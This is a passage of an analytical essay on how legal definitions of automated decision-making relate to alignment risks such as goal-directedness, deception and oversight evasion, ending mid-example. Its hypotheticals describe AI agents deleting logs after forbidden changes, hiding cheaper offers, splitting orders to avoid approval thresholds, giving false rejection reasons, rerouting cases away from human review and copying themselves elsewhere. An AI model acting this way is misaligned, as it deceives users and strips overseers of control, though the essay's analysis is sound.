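# How legal definitions of automated decision-making relate to the risks that alignment researchers study

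## What a legal definition decides and what alignment researchers worry about

Automated decision-making is the use of technology to reach decisions with little or no human involvement. Data protection law regulates it mainly to protect people from unexplained computer judgments about things like their credit or job applications. Military policy and recent AI statutes have their own rules for machines that act without a person. AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and what happens when they do not. Law and alignment research share words such as "autonomous" and "decision", but apply them to different systems. A simple credit-scoring formula can legally count as automated decision-making, while an AI system that conceals its actions from its developer may not.

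The credit score comes from a real dispute, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that, under the ruling, a credit agency engages in automated decision-making when it produces repayment scores automatically and lenders rely heavily on them. The test does not depend on how sophisticated the system is.

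An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Suppose one maintains software on its developer's own servers, makes a change the developer had forbidden, and deletes the log entries that would show it. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply, because the agent has made no decision about a person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not apply either, because its definition requires automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to process personal data and produce output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.

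Privacy legislators were not trying to cover that agent, so it would be odd to blame them for leaving it out. *Mapping AI Policy*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. It notes that the media describe both Colorado's 2024 AI Act (since replaced) and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, although the Colorado act targeted bias in decisions about people and SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Readers can learn very little about what a law covers from the label "AI law", and more from its definitions.

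### The three jobs of a definition

A legal definition can determine whether a law applies, what a duty requires, or which incidents a company must report. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a statute that contains all three kinds of definition.

A law's scope test is the condition that decides whether the law covers a system or decision. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The statute identifies these models by the amount of computation used to train them, which must exceed 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. A company can check whether it meets both thresholds without knowing how its model behaves.

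Other definitions determine what a duty requires. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a document explaining how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk", including the risk that a model used inside the company will end up "circumventing oversight mechanisms". How much the company must look for depends on the definition of "catastrophic". The legislature set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" similarly determines what a company owes a person who asks it to reconsider a refusal. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output.

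Reporting rules also depend on definitions. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such a case counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

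A property that doesn't work as a scope test may still work in a reporting rule. Every company has to be able to determine from a scope test whether the law covers it, preferably before it spends money on training, and nobody can know at that point whether a model will deceive. A reporting rule applies to one event that has already happened, and investigators may have logs to examine. California's legislators evidently had this in mind when they ordered the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does fairly well on these criteria, and deception would do badly. So the omission of deception from a scope test is weak evidence that a law ignores it.

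Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, their handbook of legal AI definitions, that drafters often copy the definition of AI from earlier texts, and that the terms around it, such as "deployer" or "consequential decision", often matter more in determining whom the law covers and when.

### Goal-directedness, deception and oversight evasion

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into a normative problem, choosing what AI systems ought to do, and a technical one, getting them to do it. A system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. The technical failures the paper lists include familiar ones, such as false statements and leaks of private information. The list also includes AI systems recognising when people are testing them for safety and sometimes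 concealing their misalignment, both of which bear directly on oversight.

Behind these worries lie three properties, and an agent that does someone's shopping can illustrate each of them.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained and predicted as the pursuit of a goal. An agent asked to buy eggs searches a second shop when the first has none, and books a courier when the second does not deliver. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to buy eggs can predict these steps quite well, probably better than someone who has read its code. Goal-directedness makes agents useful, but it also produces bad purchases. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They explain that nobody can list every constraint in advance, so an agent may satisfy its instruction and still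 exceed what the user wanted.

A system deceives someone when it causes them to hold a false belief in a way that serves the system's goal. Riedl and Desai describe an agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive offer, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. They treat this as a failure of loyalty, and in their version the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. If the agent also reports $450 as the best price it could find, it has deceived the user. Riedl and Desai also mention an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Anyone who trusted the chatbot held a false belief about the fare, but this was an error rather than deception because it served no apparent goal of the chatbot's.

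A system evades oversight when it acts to avoid monitoring, correction or shutdown. Suppose an office sends every purchase above $100 to a manager for approval, and its shopping agent needs $180 of printer supplies. The agent places two orders of $90. It evaded oversight if it split the order to stay under the threshold, but not if it did so because two suppliers each had half the goods. The invoices may look the same in both cases.

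The three properties can occur separately. The agent that hides the $425 offer deceives its user, while the company that runs it stays in full control and may be pleased with the result. SB 53's rule on deceptive techniques would not apply to that agent even if it ran on a frontier model, because the rule concerns deception of the developer. Evasion can also happen without deception, as when an agent openly ignores a command to stop. These definitions all describe behaviour, and none requires a system to have beliefs or intentions in the human sense. Kolt and colleagues make a similar caveat about words like "reason" and "act", which they use for AI systems only for simplicity.

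### Why autonomy is a different thing

Much of the law on automated decisions depends on autonomy, meaning whether a system acts without a human. Autonomy in this sense can be mistaken for the dangers just described.

A thermostat is autonomous, because it switches the heating on and off for years without anyone's approval, but it is harmless. It is also barely goal-directed, since knowing how its switch works predicts its behaviour just as well as describing it as pursuing 20 degrees. If the shopping agent can't buy anything until the user presses "buy", it has no autonomy over the purchase. It still deceives the user supervising it if it displays the $450 offer as the cheapest and leaves out the one at $425.

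There is still a decent case for regulating autonomy. Riedl and Desai point out that a system that only produces text is relatively passive, which limits the harm it can do, since a person has to interpret the output and act on it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, suggests that lawmakers could use a system's ability to make decisions without human involvement as a criterion for addressing some risks from loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. On this view, human involvement is a useful safeguard whatever goal the system pursues.

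That argument concerns how much damage a faulty system can do before someone intervenes, not whether the system is faulty. Intervention also depends on that person receiving honest information, which a deceptive system withholds.

### Criteria for judging a definition

Schuett also derives requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law, and four of them are the most useful for comparing the rules on autonomy.

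A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's purpose, which in the EU violates the principle of proportionality. It is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover, which makes the law less effective. It is precise if it is clear whether a case falls under it, as the EU principle of legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine both require. It is practicable if making that determination takes little effort and needs only information that people typically have. Schuett adds that people without expert knowledge should be able to understand a definition, and that it should remain usable as technology changes.

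Existing definitions of AI do poorly on this test. Many cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians because it fails to achieve its goals, even though it is plainly dangerous. Schuett also endorses an older complaint by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that replacing "intelligence" with "goal" only swaps one hard-to-define term for another. Anyone who hopes to write goal-directedness into a statute has to answer that complaint.

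He proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define scope by technical approach, application and capability, preferably in combination. Capabilities are a precise criterion, but used alone they can group together systems with very different risks. An industrial robot and a vending machine, for example, can both move physical objects.

Schuett answers the objection that courts handle vague words all the time. He argues that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is extremely vague, and that leaving the term to judges would only pass the problem to them. This reply is convincing for scope tests, which thousands of companies must apply to themselves. It is less convincing for reporting rules, where vague wording causes fewer problems because a developer applies it to a particular event.

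Whether a legal definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on the law's objective, so critics of a definition have to state which objective they assume. If the aim is to protect people from opaque decisions about their credit, the definition should include SCHUFA's scores and exclude the log-deleting agent. The same definition is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive if the aim is to catch misaligned systems, because it covers the scores and misses the agent.

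### Four ways a law can relate to a property

Whether a law "covers" deception, or either of the other properties, is rarely a yes-or-no matter. There are four possibilities, from the most direct to the least:

1. The law names the property. SB 53 does this for deception in its list of reportable incidents.
2. The law uses a proxy, a feature that is easier to check and that lawmakers expect to accompany the property. The absence of a human can be a proxy for the risk of losing control.
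3. The law imposes a duty that might reveal the property. A Colorado reviewer who examines the primary evidence could notice that a system had left out facts in an applicant's favour.
4. The law leaves the property out. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies in the same way whether or not a system resists correction.

This scale measures how directly a law's wording refers to a property, not how well the law protects people. SB 53 names deception but attaches several conditions, so a broad proxy or a well-designed duty could cover more real cases. The same law can also fall on different steps of the scale for different properties.

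Lawmakers and officials have taken five main approaches: the GDPR, SB 53, state rules on ADMT, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the EU AI Act. Among the state rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency uses a narrower definition of ADMT than Colorado does. Cavello and colleagues note that the EU AI Act takes its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

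| Approach | Key phrase | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Whether a human takes the decision |
| US state rules on ADMT | "substantially replace human decisionmaking" (California); "materially influence" (Colorado) | How far a system's output shapes a decision about a person |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "select and engage targets" | Whether a weapon, once activated, needs an operator to choose and attack its targets |
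| EU AI Act | "varying levels of autonomy" | What kind of system it is |
| Frontier-model laws such as SB 53 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | What a very large model does or might do |

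## The GDPR test of whether a decision is made solely by automated means

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A French law of 1978 already prohibited authorities and companies from judging someone's behaviour solely on the basis of a computer profile, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule. When the European Commission explained its draft of that directive in 1992, it worried that human decision-makers would give computer output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. Read literally, however, "solely" covers only decisions in which nobody takes part, not those in which a person relies too heavily on a computer. Regulators and judges have spent years dealing with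 this mismatch.

### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, their performance at work or whether they will pay their bills. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a certain income makes decisions solely by automated means, just as a neural network can.

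A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses housing benefit or a border agency turns a traveller away. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The main guidance on it comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the group's guidelines, which it revised in 2018 and the EDPB then endorsed, companies should consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against people. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care and university places usually qualify. Targeted advertising usually does not, but it may if a company keeps showing high-interest loans to people it knows to be in financial trouble.

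A company may still automate a significant decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion.

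Much of the argument about the exceptions is over the word "necessary". The Working Party read it narrowly, so that automation is not necessary if the company could effectively reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. A lender with forty applications a week would have a weaker case.

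Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 applies only when a person invokes it or binds companies from the outset. If people have to invoke it, a company can automate freely until somebody objects, and few applicants know whether a human looked at their file. The Working Party treated Article 22 as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice confirmed this reading in its SCHUFA judgment.

### When human involvement counts

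Under the Working Party's guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. An employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, the company should also record how much its employees take part in the decision and at what stage.

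Suppose a housing association's software rejects 300 applicants, and an employee approves the list in two minutes. The association has made 300 solely automated decisions. If she opens each file, weighs it against the output and can accept someone the software rejected, Article 22 does not apply. The case is harder if the employee has plenty of time and authority but sees only the software's summary of each file. Her review probably falls short of the guidelines' standard, because she has not considered all the relevant data. She also cannot tell if the summary leaves something out.

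Courts have examined whether claimed human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers the company suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

These standards concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge and access to the file. A company does not have to show that such reviewers catch mistakes. Experiments on human reviewers can test whether they do.

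### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

Careful review by the lender's staff would not have helped the woman in the SCHUFA case much, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. She had asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind her score and delete entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

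SCHUFA argued that it supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. Under that argument, the company that had the formula would not have owed applicants an explanation. Only a lender that made an automated decision would have had to explain its logic, and lenders usually do not have the formula.

The Court considered the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, partly because the GDPR's preamble refers to measures as well as decisions. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low, and concluded that a score on which a lender "draws strongly" itself significantly affects the applicant. It added that a narrower reading would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22 when several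 of them share the work.

The Court widened the reach of "solely" without redefining the word, by treating the earlier step of producing the score at SCHUFA, where no human took part, as the decision. An employee of the lender may well have been involved between the score and the refusal, but as long as the lender drew strongly on the score, her involvement made no difference to SCHUFA's obligations. The Court did not settle how much she would have to do for her involvement to count.

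The ruling makes the test less clear, because whether SCHUFA makes a decision now depends on what its customers do with the score. The same score is a decision if one bank rejects everyone below a cut-off, and perhaps only information if another bank treats it as one factor among ten. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score, so the test has become less practicable in Schuett's sense. The Court also set no percentage or other threshold for "strongly".

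The reasoning also extends beyond credit. A company that ranks job applicants for employers who interview only the top twenty looks a lot like SCHUFA. If the employers regularly interview people further down the list, the company has a decent argument that its case is different, because the Court ruled on facts where a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. Germany has a statute on it, and the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether that statute was a valid authorisation under Article 22, while noting that those judges had serious doubts.

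### What a company has to explain

Once a score counts as a decision, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15, the GDPR's right of access. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C‑203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to explain its logic. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the parties disputed what a sufficient explanation would contain.

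The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, since most people could not use either. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. It might say, for example, that an income €200 higher would have been enough. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. An agency that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access.

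A company can manage to explain a decision made with a points-based scorecard. With a large neural network, it may not know why the model produced a particular output, and its explanation may be only a plausible reconstruction. The Working Party had already refused to accept complexity as an excuse, and the Court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, so the company bears the risk of getting it wrong. A customer would still find it hard to tell whether a plausible explanation is true.

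### The UK's rewording

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

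The UK Parliament thereby put into statute roughly what EU regulators have in guidelines, which keeps companies from mistakenly reading "solely" literally. Because the statute refers to profiling, a British court could also reach a result like SCHUFA's if a lender's employee only acts on a score. But the UK definition concerns the human's part in the final decision, whereas the EU ruling extends duties to the company that produced the score.

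The Act made it clearer which decisions the rule covers, but it also relaxed the rule. British companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter rules now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

### The Digital Omnibus

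The EU is considering a smaller change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the negotiations among member states, includes the Commission's wording for Article 22. The Commission would replace the right that Article 22 gives people with a rule allowing solely automated decisions with significant effects "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It would also specify that the contract exception can apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

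Today, an applicant rejected by the lender that receives forty applications a week can argue that automation was not necessary because a clerk could easily have assessed them all. That argument fails under the Commission's text, which requires the credit assessment to be necessary for the loan contract but does not require automating it to be necessary. The applicant could still demand human intervention afterwards, because the Commission did not change the paragraph on safeguards.

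The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern because a company cannot easily predict whether a judge will think that humans could have done the job. A strict reading also makes the exception nearly useless, since humans can make almost any decision given enough time. The Commission's one limit is that a company with a choice of equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one.

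In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making and says the proposal would weaken it. Employees' representatives have objected to the package more broadly. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights. Turki also notes that the Commission had not carried out a comprehensive impact assessment.

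The best argument against the change to Article 22 is that human review on request, after an automated decision, helps only people who know they can ask for it and have the time and confidence to do so. Every applicant gets human consideration if a person makes the initial decision. The loss of the word "right" probably matters less, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition, and "only where" is arguably a clearer way to write one.

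Member states were cautious from the start. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Germany asked for noticeable simplification, especially for small businesses, without lowering the GDPR's level of protection. In February the governments seemed to have dropped the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

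The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, returns Article 22 to its old form, as critics of the Commission's proposal wanted. It first states the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, then lists the exceptions and safeguards. But the draft keeps much of the substance of the Commission's proposal, and its explanatory recital still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

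Some supporters of reform dislike the Council's approach for the opposite reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council is trimming the binding text and expanding the recitals, which gives more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. The complaint is about the GDPR and cookie rules in general, but it would apply to Article 22 if the final law left the point about necessity to a recital, because recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. The May draft also keeps the EDPB's task of issuing guidelines on when companies may base decisions on profiling.

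EU ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). White's summary in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. The May draft is therefore the best guide to what governments want on Article 22, though it may have been edited since.

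Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, and by late October it had none. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed over 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and the cookie rules. Parliament moved faster on a separate package for the AI Act, which it approved in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). As of December 2026, the Digital Omnibus on the GDPR has no final text, and the original Article 22 remains the law.

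### The case for the test

The strongest reason to keep a rule like Article 22 is that a person can consider facts about an applicant that a score like SCHUFA's leaves out. The agency assumed that the woman would behave as people like her had behaved. This assumption may work well enough for a bank with 100,000 customers and still be wrong about her. Perhaps an illness explains her unpaid bills, and she has since recovered. A person with the authority to decide can take this into account, even if the system's designers didn't think of it. The applicant can also ask that person for reasons, and a manager or a judge can hold them responsible for bad ones.

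On this view, people have an interest in having someone answer for decisions about them, however accurate the decisions are. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, an applicant it wrongly refuses needs someone to turn to at least as much as if the system were less accurate, because everyone else will tend to trust it.

The argument also explains why the test does not depend on the technology used. A rule written around the neural networks of 2016 would have needed revision by now, while the French rule of 1978 still makes sense when applied to a language model. A company can largely check its own compliance by looking at who sees the file, what they may change and how often they change it. Neither the company nor a regulator needs to know what happens inside the model. SCHUFA makes this check harder for companies that sell scores to others, but most companies know how they make their own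 decisions.

Critics can reply that human deciders are also biased and tired, and that a clerk who follows a rulebook may be no more responsive to applicants than a computer. Article 22 does not guarantee a good decision. Its defenders can answer that a faulty system may repeat its mistake for every applicant in the country, while a biased clerk affects only the cases they handle.

Article 22 no longer applies to a decision once a company provides meaningful human involvement. If a competent employee reviews an applicant's file and misjudges it, the applicant has no right under that article to contest the result, while an applicant whom a computer correctly refused may have that right. Companies also have a reason to provide just enough review to avoid the rule, whether or not it does any good.

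### Goal-directedness, deception and oversight evasion under Article 22

Article 22 does not mention goal-directedness, so the same rule applies to a fixed formula and to an AI agent that plans for days if they refuse the same loan. Omitting a property is the least direct of the four ways a law can relate to it.

The connection to deception is a little closer, because the duties to explain a decision and to provide a human on request might reveal that a system is deceptive. Suppose an employer rewards a recruitment system for picking people who stay in the job. The system learns to reject applicants with a gap in their employment, but reports "lack of experience" because recruiters overrule it less often when it gives that reason. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the employer must explain the procedure it actually applied. If the employer adds five years of experience to a rejected application,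 runs it again and gets the same result, the employer has good grounds to doubt the stated reason. An employer that only copies the stated reason into a letter will not detect the deception.

Article 22 does not mention oversight evasion, although evasion can bring a decision within the rule. Suppose the recruitment system must send every borderline applicant to a human, but it starts scoring borderline applicants as clear rejections so that no human sees them. These rejections are now solely automated, and the employer may be breaking the law without knowing it. The same would be true if a software bug had misrouted the files, because Article 22 depends on whether a human took part, regardless of the reason.

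The absence of a human is a poor proxy for the risk of losing control when systems mislead people. Article 22 covers decisions made by a crude formula that nobody supervises, but it probably doesn't cover a decision in which a system deceives a diligent reviewer with full authority and access to the whole file, because a human has taken part.

Many of the actions that worry alignment researchers, like those of the log-deleting agent, are not decisions about people. Article 22 also does not cover an agent that copies itself to another company's computers, however autonomous or damaging it is. Other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to report a data breach, may apply if such an agent exposes personal data.

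## US state laws that ask how much a system influences a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a competent person takes a real part in a decision, even if a computer's recommendation changed that person's mind. Colorado's act covers such cases from 1 January 2027, because it applies to technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, whether or not a human makes the decision. California's privacy regulator considered a similar test but chose one much closer to the GDPR's. New York City has had its own rule for hiring software since 2023, so we can look there for evidence of how such tests work in practice.

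### Colorado's test

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The law defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) very broadly, but most of its duties apply only to "covered" ADMT, which is used to materially influence a consequential decision. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, homes, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

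Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, a system materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

Suppose a loan officer has read an applicant's whole file and is inclined to approve the loan, but refuses it after seeing that the bank's software gave the applicant a low score. The act covers the software, even though she had full authority and did her job carefully. If she had refused the loan before looking at the score, the act would not cover the software.

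A long list of exclusions narrows the test. It covers calculators, databases, spell-checkers and firewalls, as well as spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also covers tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A general chatbot is exempt if it is not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits using it for them. The act also excludes advertising, search and fraud prevention. Most uses by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are excluded as well, except in hiring.

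The duties mostly concern information. A developer must tell its customers what a system is for, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, and how to monitor it. A company that uses the system must notify people that it does, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong data, but not scores or predictions. They can also ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

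Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work requires 0.4 of a full-time post.

### California's test

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a system counts as ADMT if it processes personal information and its computations replace or "substantially replace" human decisions. The regulations treat substantial replacement almost as a yes-or-no question rather than a matter of degree. It occurs when a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement.

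Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the loan officer who changed her mind knows what the score means, she meets all three conditions, and the bank's software is not ADMT in California. The conditions resemble those in the EU guidelines on Article 22 but, unlike the guidelines, they are binding.

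Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). PYMNTS, a business news site, describes significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A business has to notify people before it uses ADMT on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system processed their information. If a human takes part but does not meet the three conditions, the business must describe what that person does, so a company with a token reviewer has to disclose that reviewer's limited role to applicants.

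The right to opt out has large exceptions. A business does not have to offer it if people can appeal the decision to a human with the authority to overturn it. An employer also does not have to offer it for hiring if the employer uses the system only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The agency's first draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, such as a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor, according to *What Is ADMT?*, a guide from the human resources association SHRM. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected that the agency was turning a limited privacy statute into broad AI regulation, and argued that the opt-out should apply only to decisions without human involvement. The final definition is essentially the one businesses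 had asked for. The agency published the revised text in May 2025 and adopted it that July, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to AI. One commenter feared that companies would now claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making, whatever its maker calls it.

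### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, also had a test based on influence. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. It differed in its duties, requiring developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments.

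SB 26-189 repealed all of those provisions, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, describes what remains as a narrower set of transparency and disclosure requirements. But the range of technology covered grew in one respect, because the new definition includes any computation on personal data, with or without AI.

Some of the reasons for the repeal came from outside the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to mounting concern about overregulation, which also showed in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* also mentions pressure from the administration. Polis had convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, whose draft (2026) already contained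 the phrase "materially influence". Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new act, argued for it in a press release from the Colorado Senate Democrats, saying that people who lose a home, a job or health care because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes.

Rodriguez makes a good argument for notices and corrections, but they don't replace the impact assessment. An employer that assesses a hiring tool in advance can discover that it rejects far more women than men, even if no applicant complains. An applicant who asks for a review sees only her own case. She may still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, which the new act leaves in place, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

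### The xAI challenge

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act on 9 April 2026, before the repeal. In its complaint, quoted in Law360's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI called the act an attempt to embed the state's preferred views in AI systems. xAI also argued that the act was too vague, burdened companies in other states and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

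The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

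Three days later the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case until it rules on an injunction that xAI intends to request. xAI had agreed not to request it until the Attorney General finished writing the rules that implement the act. Accounts of the resulting pause in enforcement differ. Jenner & Block mention only a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported a general pause lasting until 14 days after the ruling.

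The repeal removed the main target of the equal protection argument, because SB 26-189 contains no duty to prevent disparities. xAI could still challenge "materially influence" as vague. The court's order also refers to rules under "any legislation that may replace or amend" the 2024 act, so the case did not automatically end with the repeal. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the litigation was continuing, enforcement was suspended, and the Attorney General would hold a hearing on 26 October on his proposed rules. SB 26-189 requires him to adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027. Companies have to prepare for that date without knowing whether anyone will enforce the act then.

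### A ranking of 200 applicants

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20 and hires one of those applicants, and nobody opens the other 180.

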